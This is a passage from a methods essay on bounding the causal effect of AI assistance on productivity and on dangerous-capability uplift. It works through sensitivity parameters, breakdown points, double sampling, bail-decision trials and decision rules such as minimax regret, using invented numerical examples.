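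Suppose the analyst pairs each of the 400 users with a similar non-user. In 190 pairs, exactly one of the two finishes on time, and in 135 of those pairs (71%) it is the user. If AI made no difference to anyone and the choice to use it were random within pairs, we would expect it to be the user about half the time. Hidden confounding can raise that expected share as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), which reaches 71% when Γ is 2.45. After allowing for sampling error, the evidence that AI helped stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.9. At that value, one person in a pair might have a 58% chance of using AI and the other a 42% chance, which is a fairly modest difference.

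Γ places no limit on how well the hidden trait predicts success, so its worst case is a trait that perfectly predicts who will finish on time. The E-value limits both relationships but measures them differently. In the example where only strong workers ever use AI, no finite Γ is large enough to cover the confounding, even though the E-value is only 3. An analyst who reports either number should explain what kind of confounder it describes and ideally compare that confounder with a trait the company recorded, such as past performance ratings.

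### When adopters were already pulling ahead

Records from before anyone had AI allow a better comparison, called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in users' output with the change in non-users' output over the same period, which removes any constant gap between the groups. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is false if strong workers are more likely to use AI and also improve faster, as they might.

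In 2023, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed using trends before adoption to limit how badly the parallel-trends assumption can fail. The analyst assumes that, without AI, the gap between the groups would have changed in any period after adoption by at most M times its largest change in any period before. Suppose the gap's largest quarterly change before adoption was 2 points, and it then grew by 6 points in the first quarter after. At M = 1, changes unrelated to AI could account for up to 2 points in either direction, so AI's effect is between 4 and 8 points. The conclusion that AI helps has a breakdown point of M = 3, where the range first includes zero.

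The limit loosens over time because the drift can accumulate. If the gap is still 6 points higher in the second quarter, the trend could account for 4 of those points at M = 1, and the breakdown point falls to 1.5. If the gap is still 6 points higher in the third quarter, the breakdown point falls to 1. A lasting effect is therefore harder to defend than an immediate one of the same size.

A second version of the method suits a gap that was already growing steadily. If it grew by 2 points every quarter before adoption, the analyst can attribute 2 of the first quarter's 6 points to that trend and 4 to AI, then assume a limit on how much the trend could have changed. A limit of 1 point per quarter gives an effect of 3 to 5 points. Neither version helps much if something else changed when AI was adopted. A company that introduced AI along with a new training course can't separate their effects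 by studying earlier quarters.

Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, includes these bounds in a plan for studying Canadian firms. The study would compare firms by the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, went to jobs AI could help with. It would not compare adopters with non-adopters, because early adopters may be the firms with the most to gain. The bounds are needed because firms with a larger share might already have been growing faster.

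So far, Agyekum has tested the method only on 20,000 simulated firms with a known effect. In the simulation, a common check for unequal earlier trends gave false alarms far too often when the data covered only about 40 industries. Researchers who treat that check as pass or fail might abandon a sound study. Bounds give a range instead of a pass-or-fail result, but they too need accurate estimates of sampling error.

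### Adding a trial to everyday records

A company might have a small trial of volunteers and records for everyone else. The volunteers may be unusual, and the people in the records chose for themselves whether to use AI. *Data Fusion for Partial Identification of Causal Effects* (Lanners, Rudin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources without assuming that either is free of bias.

One method uses two sensitivity parameters. The first, ρ, measures hidden confounding as the largest proportional difference between the average outcomes of users and non-users under the same condition. The second, γ, measures how poorly the trial generalizes as the largest proportional difference between people outside the trial and similar people in it.

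Suppose the trial's volunteers take 70 minutes on a task with AI and 100 without it. Among the other staff, half use AI and average 60 minutes, while the rest average 105. With ρ at 0.2, the current non-users would take between 48 and 72 minutes with AI, so all staff outside the trial would average between 54 and 66 with AI. With γ at 0.1, that average must be within 10% of the volunteers' 70 minutes, or between 63 and 77. If both limits hold, the average is between 63 and 66.

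| Limits | Minutes with AI | Minutes without AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 only | 54 to 66 | 94.5 to 115.5 | 28.5 to 61.5 |
| γ = 0.1 only | 63 to 77 | 90 to 110 | 13 to 47 |
| Both | 63 to 66 | 94.5 to 110 | 28.5 to 47 |

Here the everyday records give the lower end of the time saving and the trial gives the upper end. The conclusion that AI saves time is also hard to overturn. It holds for any ρ if γ is below 0.17, and for any γ if ρ is below 0.54.

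Lanners and colleagues plot the results for every pair of ρ and γ as a breakdown frontier with four zones. In the conclusive zone, the effect has a clear sign even after allowing for sampling error. In the tentative zone, both estimated bounds have the same sign, but sampling error could change that. In the inconclusive zone, the range between the bounds includes zero. The fourth zone contains the pairs that are incompatible with the data. In the example, ρ and γ can't both be zero, because the staff outside the trial would then have to average both 60 and 70 minutes with AI. The data can therefore show that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

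Lanners and colleagues applied the method to Project STAR, a large study of class sizes in Tennessee schools. They found that the study's results on third-grade test scores were robust to both kinds of failure at once, on average and in several subgroups.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Nobody sees whether a person detained by a judge would have offended on release, or whether an applicant refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes AI uplift hard to measure in any job that consists of such decisions, because the outcomes that would show whether a refusal was a mistake are missing.

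Suppose a bank approves 80% of applications and 10% of those borrowers default. If the bank had approved everyone, the worst-case range for the default rate would be 8% to 28%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses assumed limits on how much default rates would differ between rejected and approved applicants with similar records to narrow such ranges. If the rejected applicants' default rate would be 0 to 10 percentage points higher than the approved applicants' rate, the overall rate would be between 10% and 12%.

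Researchers in one study limited the outcome directly because a measure like Γ requires the analyst to judge how hidden traits affected past decisions. That can be difficult when several people were involved, such as a bank that offered a loan and a customer who decided whether to take it. The researchers studied loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden differences suggested that a standard credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes, so they calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

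### A judge with and without a risk score

A randomized trial can answer part of the question without any such limit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or imposes cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. The scores come from a fixed formula much simpler than a modern AI model.

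The judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved. We can count only the first kind of error, but the trial still identifies exactly how much the scores change the total. Suppose that for every 100 cases, the judge alone releases 60 people who behave and 15 who misbehave, while the judge with the scores releases 61 who behave and 12 who misbehave. Randomization gives both groups the same share of people who would behave if released, so releasing one more of them means one fewer unnecessary cash bail. Together with the three fewer releases of people who misbehave, the scores would prevent four errors per 100 cases, though we wouldn't know how many errors the judge still makes.

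This reasoning requires that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so the people arrested were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen their scores. It also requires that seeing the scores in one case doesn't influence the judge in later cases where the judge doesn't see scores.

In the real data, which covered 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases when shown it and 70% when not. The scores did not significantly change the judge's error rate. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In an earlier trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues describe, releases without bail rose from 14% to 60%, but the trial combined a risk tool with telephone reminders, so the tool may not have caused the increase.

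No court let the formula make the decisions alone, but researchers can compute its recommendation for every past case. The judge's decisions without the scores divide the cases as follows.

| Judge | Formula | Share of cases | Do we see how the person behaves after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | Yes |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | Yes |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | No |
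| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | No, but the decisions are the same |

Only the third row makes the comparison uncertain. Suppose a quarter of the people in the second row offended. For that row, the formula would have prevented about 5 harmful releases but imposed about 16 unnecessary bails per 100 cases. If everyone in the third row would have behaved, the formula would correct 9 of the judge's errors but still make about 1 more error overall than the judge. If they would all have offended, it would make about 20 more errors than the judge.

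That range is about 19 points wide, twice the share of cases in the third row. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why using both halves of the trial narrows the range. After seeing the scores, the judge imposed bail against the recommendation in only 7.4% of cases. This revealed more outcomes, so the range can be at most about 15 points wide.

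Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Whether that makes the formula worse depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a harmful release. When the concern was people missing court, the judge's decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a harmful release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

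The same calculation works for any AI system that researchers can run on the old cases. Given the same facts as the formula, Meta's language model Llama 3 also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge and made more errors overall. Researchers could test Llama 3's successors on the same records without another trial. They would still have to interpret the error counts carefully, because the analysis treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released without it, even if that person would pay the bail and offend anyway.

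These were interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county. The judge also had information about each case that the formula and the language model lacked.

### Using a language model to narrow the range

People who don't report an outcome often leave other evidence behind, such as a chat transcript or an unfinished draft. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model's assessments of that evidence to narrow the worst-case range. The method works even if the assessments are biased or often wrong. It assumes only that, among people with the same true outcome and the same recorded characteristics, the assessment is unrelated to whether the person reported the outcome.

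Suppose 50 of 100 customers rate a service, and 40 of them are satisfied. The worst-case range for all 100 customers is 40% to 90%. A language model reads every transcript and marks the problem as solved for 90% of the satisfied customers who left ratings and 30% of the dissatisfied ones. It also marks it as solved for 60% of the silent customers. If it treats silent customers with the same opinion in the same way, and g is the share of them who are satisfied, then

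0.9g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.6,

so g is 0.5 and 65% of all customers are satisfied. Taking the model's 60% at face value would have given 70%, and ignoring the silent customers would have given 80%.

This example gives a single number because both the opinion and the assessment have only two possible values. If customers rate the service from 1 to 5 and the model answers only yes or no, many combinations of ratings fit the data, so the result is a range instead of a single number.

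The assumption can fail if the model's assessment also reflects something else that affects who responds, such as a customer's impatience. Chen and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity parameter, which limits how much the odds of staying silent for customers with a given assessment can differ from the average for all customers with the same opinion. If they can differ by a factor of up to 1.2, the 65% in the example becomes a range of about 62% to 68%.

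Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers used language models to simulate which customers would have left a rating. The range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide without the assessments and 0.23 points wide with them. Asking the model to act as a neutral auditor gave narrower ranges than asking it to imitate the customer. Narrow factual questions, such as whether the problem was solved, were less likely to break the assumption.

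In the simulation, the chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between customers with the same rating but different assessments. The difference might be larger among real customers, and nobody can measure it directly when the missing ratings are unknown.

An uplift study could apply the method to participants who drop out by having a model score their unfinished work. The analyst should do this separately for people with and without AI, because a language model may score AI-assisted writing more generously. The assumption would also fail if people who would eventually have succeeded dropped out because their draft looked bad, since the model would be scoring the same draft that made them quit.

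## How should a range be reported and used in a decision?

A report on AI uplift should let readers see at what point its assumptions become too strong for them to believe. It should state the estimand, the unobserved quantities, the range of uplift as each assumption is added, the sampling error around each range, and the breakdown point of the conclusion. Researchers should choose their assumptions before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep adding assumptions until the range excludes zero.

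Suppose a company has 400 analysts and randomly picks 200 of them to have an AI assistant while they write a report. In each group, 160 analysts send their report to an auditor who doesn't know which reports involved AI. The auditor passes 104 of the reports from the AI group (65%) and 80 of the others (50%). The company could summarize the result like this:

> We estimated how offering the assistant to our analysts changes the share of reports that pass a blind audit, compared with the software they already had. A fifth of the analysts in each group sent the auditor no report, and we don't know how many of these missing reports would have passed. If we assume nothing about them, the effect is between −8 and +32 percentage points (−16 to +40 with sampling error). If the missing reports in each group would have passed at a rate within 25 points of the audited ones, the effect is between +5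 and +25 points (−4 to +34 with sampling error). If the two rates are equal, it is +15 points. We can't conclude that the assistant helps if the rates could differ by 37.5 points, or by about 15 points once we allow for sampling error.

A manager who thinks the missing analysts forgot to send their reports might accept the 15-point gain. One who suspects they held back bad work has to decide whether a 15-point difference is plausible, and could check earlier audits.

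### What existing guidance requires

None of the main guidance for AI studies would lead an analyst to produce that summary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closest in breadth, with 33 guidelines. Guideline 29 calls for robustness checks and sensitivity analyses for matters such as the choice of statistical model, the handling of missing data and changes to the AI system during the study. Other guidelines would help an analyst calculate bounds, because they call for tracking who actually uses AI, grading outputs blind and monitoring dropouts in each condition.

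But none of the 33 requires bounds or a breakdown point, and robustness checks can all omit the same quantity. Twenty regressions on handover times might all give a saving close to 30 minutes, and none would include rework. The suggested wording for a finding includes the estimate and its confidence interval but not any unobserved quantity.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. They caution that these aren't sufficient for uplift studies, for which they offer only preliminary advice. Developers should report the uncertainty in each score and any results from alternative test conditions. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand.

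That last requirement resembles a breakdown point, but it concerns results that the developer could observe. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If two other conditions hold and the uplift is known only to be between 12 and 40 points, the risk level depends on the unobserved quantity that produces that range, and the rule doesn't specify what the developer should do.

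Lijo's ten-item checklist is the only one of the three that requires identified sets by name. It requires them for the share of tasks on which AI helps and the share that a model does reliably. It also requires blind audits in both conditions, and the break-even defect cost when AI is faster but lets through more errors. To claim that a model's output needs no review, researchers would need about 3/q audits with no failures, where q is the highest error rate they would tolerate. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 audits. The checklist has no item on dropouts or on sensitivity analysis in general.

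In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the researchers who ran the Los Alamos pilot argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use AI. While they were designing the pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This kind of detail, which a confidence interval leaves out, led them to suggest that having AI models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment might be a useful safeguard.

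They also think that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from such studies. That is hard to reconcile with how developers use them. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require them. In any case, bounds don't depend on hypothesis tests. Notes on why participants got stuck or left can help narrow the bounds.

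A descriptive study also needs a large sample if the events that matter are rare. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the Los Alamos researchers suggest giving AI to at least 100 people to observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing even one such success, and it would take about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

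### Which extra measurements narrow the range most?

Tracking down missing results can narrow a range far more than recruiting extra participants. In the company's trial, 40 reports are missing from each group. Suppose the researchers pick 20 of these at random in each group, ask the analysts' managers for the files and obtain 16 from each group. The auditor passes 10 of the 16 from the AI group and 6 of the 16 from the other group.

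The four reports they still can't get in each group might all have passed or all have failed. Between 50% and 70% of the AI group's missing reports would therefore pass, and between 30% and 50% of the other group's. Across all analysts, the pass rate is then 62% to 66% with AI and 46% to 50% without it, so the effect is between +12 and +20 points. The width of the worst-case range has shrunk from 40 points to 8 with no assumption about why reports were missing. Including sampling error, the range is +3 to +29 points instead of −16 to +40.

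The remaining width is the original width multiplied by the share of the follow-up sample that researchers fail to obtain, here 40 × 0.2. Coppock et al. combine follow-up with worst-case bounds in this way. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) credits the name "double sampling" to Frangakis and Rubin. Ideally, the second attempt should use a different method, because someone who ignored one email may ignore another for the same reason. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) makes this point about medical records, where researchers can telephone patients or read their charts in depth.

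The table ranks several measurements by how much of a gap each one closes. The minutes refer to the 100-minute task and the points to the company's trial. All the figures are invented.

| Measurement | Range without it | Range with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging rework in both groups | −70 to +130 minutes | One value | 100% |
| Blind audits in both groups | −70 to +130 minutes | +18 to +38 minutes | 90% |
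| Following up half the missing cases | −8 to +32 points | +12 to +20 points | 80% |
| Higher pay that halves the missing share | −8 to +32 points | +3.5 to +23.5 points | 50% |
| Fixed tasks | No limit on the slowdown | One value, for a different estimand | – |

Logged rework comes top because it measures the missing quantity directly, although the log will miss any repairs after it closes.

The audit row applies if the auditor finds defects in 12% of AI-assisted outputs and 8% of unaided ones, and if every returned output has a defect the auditor would find. The extra return rate due to AI, r, then lies between −0.08 and 0.12. With both groups audited, the analyst no longer has to assume that AI never reduces rework.

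Higher pay closes a gap only if it changes what people do, and it can also change behavior for the worse. McCaslin and colleagues warn that bonuses for good results may tempt people in the control group to use AI secretly, so paying people to attend and follow the rules is safer.

Fixed tasks remove a gap that could otherwise be unlimited, but only by changing the question. A manager who wants to know how AI affects the work that staff choose for themselves may find a wide range for that work more useful than a precise answer about one assigned task.

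### When the range crosses a threshold

Suppose a developer's safety framework limits uplift to a doubling of novices' success rate, and a trial finds that the ratio of their success rate with the model to their success rate without it is between 0.8 and 3. The developer could release the model as it is, release it with safeguards, or delay it. The table gives an invented loss for each choice, depending on whether the true ratio is below or above 2.

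| Choice | Loss if uplift is below 2 | Loss if uplift is above 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret | Average loss at a 10% chance of uplift above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | **10** |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 50 | 50 | **20** | 23 |
| Delay | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 | 40 |

The *worst-case rule* picks the choice with the smallest possible loss in the worst case, so the developer would delay.

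*Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best one for the same state of the world and picks the choice whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If uplift is above 2, releasing the model as it is loses 100 and delay loses 40, so release has a regret of 60. The rule picks safeguards, whose largest regret is 20. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might owe people for a wrong decision.

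*Bayesian averaging* weights the losses by how likely each state is. A developer who sees a 10% chance that uplift is above 2 would release the model as it is. If that chance were between 29% and 67%, the developer would add safeguards, and if it were above 67%, the developer would delay the release.

Theory doesn't settle which rule to use. A common minimum standard is that a rule should be admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that every rule is admissible in a broad class of problems where the data narrow the answer only to a range.

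The worst-case rule can make the data irrelevant. Suppose an employer knows only that AI saves between −10 and +30 minutes per task. The worst case with AI is a loss of 10 minutes and the worst case without it is no change, so the rule rejects AI. It would also reject AI if the range were −1 to +90. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) notes that critics consider the rule unreasonably pessimistic, and describes minimax regret as a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to set.

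The minimax-regret rule can be to do something only part of the time, and *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) discusses such rules. The employer in the example would use AI on 75% of tasks. If AI wastes 10 minutes per task, this loses an average of 7.5 minutes per task, and if AI saves 30, not using it on the other 25% forgoes the same amount. Using AI on every task could lose 10 minutes per task, and never using it could forgo 30. Splitting the work makes sense for an employer, who could assign the tasks at random and learn from the results. It makes less sense for publishing a model's weights, because a developer can't release them to only part of the world or take them back later.

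Both rules also depend on which worst cases the analyst allows. Opocher points out that the extreme situations behind many minimax results are implausible in practice, and suggests ruling out those that the data have already contradicted. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, similarly look for the largest loss or regret only within the identified set, which they estimate from the data. Under this approach, a follow-up that narrows the range can change the decision even if the central estimate stays the same.

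### Who should have to prove what?

When a range crosses a limit, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. With a limit of 2, an inconclusive trial leads to safeguards if the developer has to show that uplift is below the limit, but to release if critics have to show that it is above. In the second case, the developer has little reason to pay for a better trial.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and they favour lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes. If a result isn't significant, they would require an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. To pass, the whole confidence interval must lie within limits chosen in advance. When results are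 missing, the interval around the whole identified set should pass this test, not just the interval for people who stayed in the study.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives can set bad precedents in a young field. That standard is sensible for a company that advertises how much time its product saves, but for a dangerous capability it would put the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm.

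The choice of limit, meaning the smallest effect that would matter, is just as important. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift requires roughly 75 people per group, about the size of the eight-week laboratory trial. Detecting a doubling requires roughly 700 per group. A developer paying for the trial has a strong reason to prefer the higher limit, so somebody else should set it.

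Giving developers the burden of proof also has drawbacks. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so the limit has to allow some uplift. Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary hinder legitimate biologists, and only large companies may be able to afford trials with 1,400 people. One compromise is to let a developer choose between proving that uplift is below the limit and adopting the safeguards without a trial.

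### From uplift to expected harm

Knowing the uplift exactly wouldn't reveal how much harm to expect. If AI doesn't change how many people attempt an attack,

extra successes = attempts × baseline success rate × (uplift ratio − 1).

A trial estimates only the ratio. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Low | High | Change in extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per decade | 2 | 50 | 25-fold |
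| Baseline success rate | 0.1% | 2% | 20-fold |
| Uplift ratio | 1.5 | 4 | 6-fold |

AI adds 0.001 successes per decade with every input at its low value and 3 with every input at its high value, a 3,000-fold difference. A perfect trial that put the ratio at exactly 2 would still leave a range of 0.002 to 1 added successes per decade. In this example, intelligence about how many people try and how often they fail would narrow the estimate more than another uplift trial.

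AI might also encourage more people to try. If 1% of attempts succeed with or without AI, and AI increased the number of attempts from 10 to 30, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. An uplift ratio of 3 with no change in attempts would produce the same increase. A trial can't detect whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try.

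A large uplift ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large risk. Vaccaro and colleagues treat uplift as infinite when people can't succeed without AI, and they would give such cases the highest level of scrutiny. But over 10 attempts, raising the success rate from zero to 0.1% adds only 0.01 expected successes, while raising it from 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5, adds one. The scrutiny may still be justified if the newly possible attack could kill far more people, since expected harm also depends on the damage from each success.

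Expert forecasts can suggest values for some of the missing inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters linked a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If all other risks stayed the same, this would imply that about a quarter of the current risk comes from the kind of people the uplift would help, because multiplying that quarter by five adds as much risk as there is today. If their share were only an eighth, the same uplift would raise total risk by 50%. The forecasts rest on judgement, not measurement, and the forecasters may also have taken a fivefold result as a sign that AI would help more skilled attackers.

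### Are wide ranges useless?

Some people will object that a range from a large loss to a large gain doesn't help a manager and gives a regulator an excuse to do nothing. The first objection is fair for some ranges, such as a net saving of between −70 and +130 minutes, which doesn't show whether an AI tool is worth buying. But if only the 30-minute saving at handover were reported, the manager would know no more about rework and would be less aware of it. The breakdown point, here 30 extra returns per 100 tasks, is more practical because the manager may be able to find out whether AI causes at least that many.

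A wide range can also be enough for a decision. In the model release example, anyone who thinks the chance that uplift exceeds 2 is between 29% and 67% would choose safeguards. A committee whose members put that chance at 30%, 45% and 60% can therefore choose safeguards without settling their disagreement.

The same figures show how much it is worth spending to narrow the range. At a 40% chance of uplift above 2, the best choice is to add safeguards, with an average loss of 32. If a study could reveal for certain whether uplift is above 2, the developer would delay the model if it is and release it unchanged if it isn't, for an average loss of 16. The study would therefore be worth up to 16. At a 10% chance it would be worth only 6, because the developer would probably release the model anyway.

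The complaint about inaction is more serious, because people can exploit uncertainty. A company that wants to avoid safeguards can point to the lower end of a range, and a rival that wants to block its product can point to the upper end. The side that benefits also has a reason not to log rework or follow up with dropouts. Regulators and companies can reduce this problem by agreeing before a study what will happen if the range crosses the limit, and setting a date after which they will act on whatever range they have.
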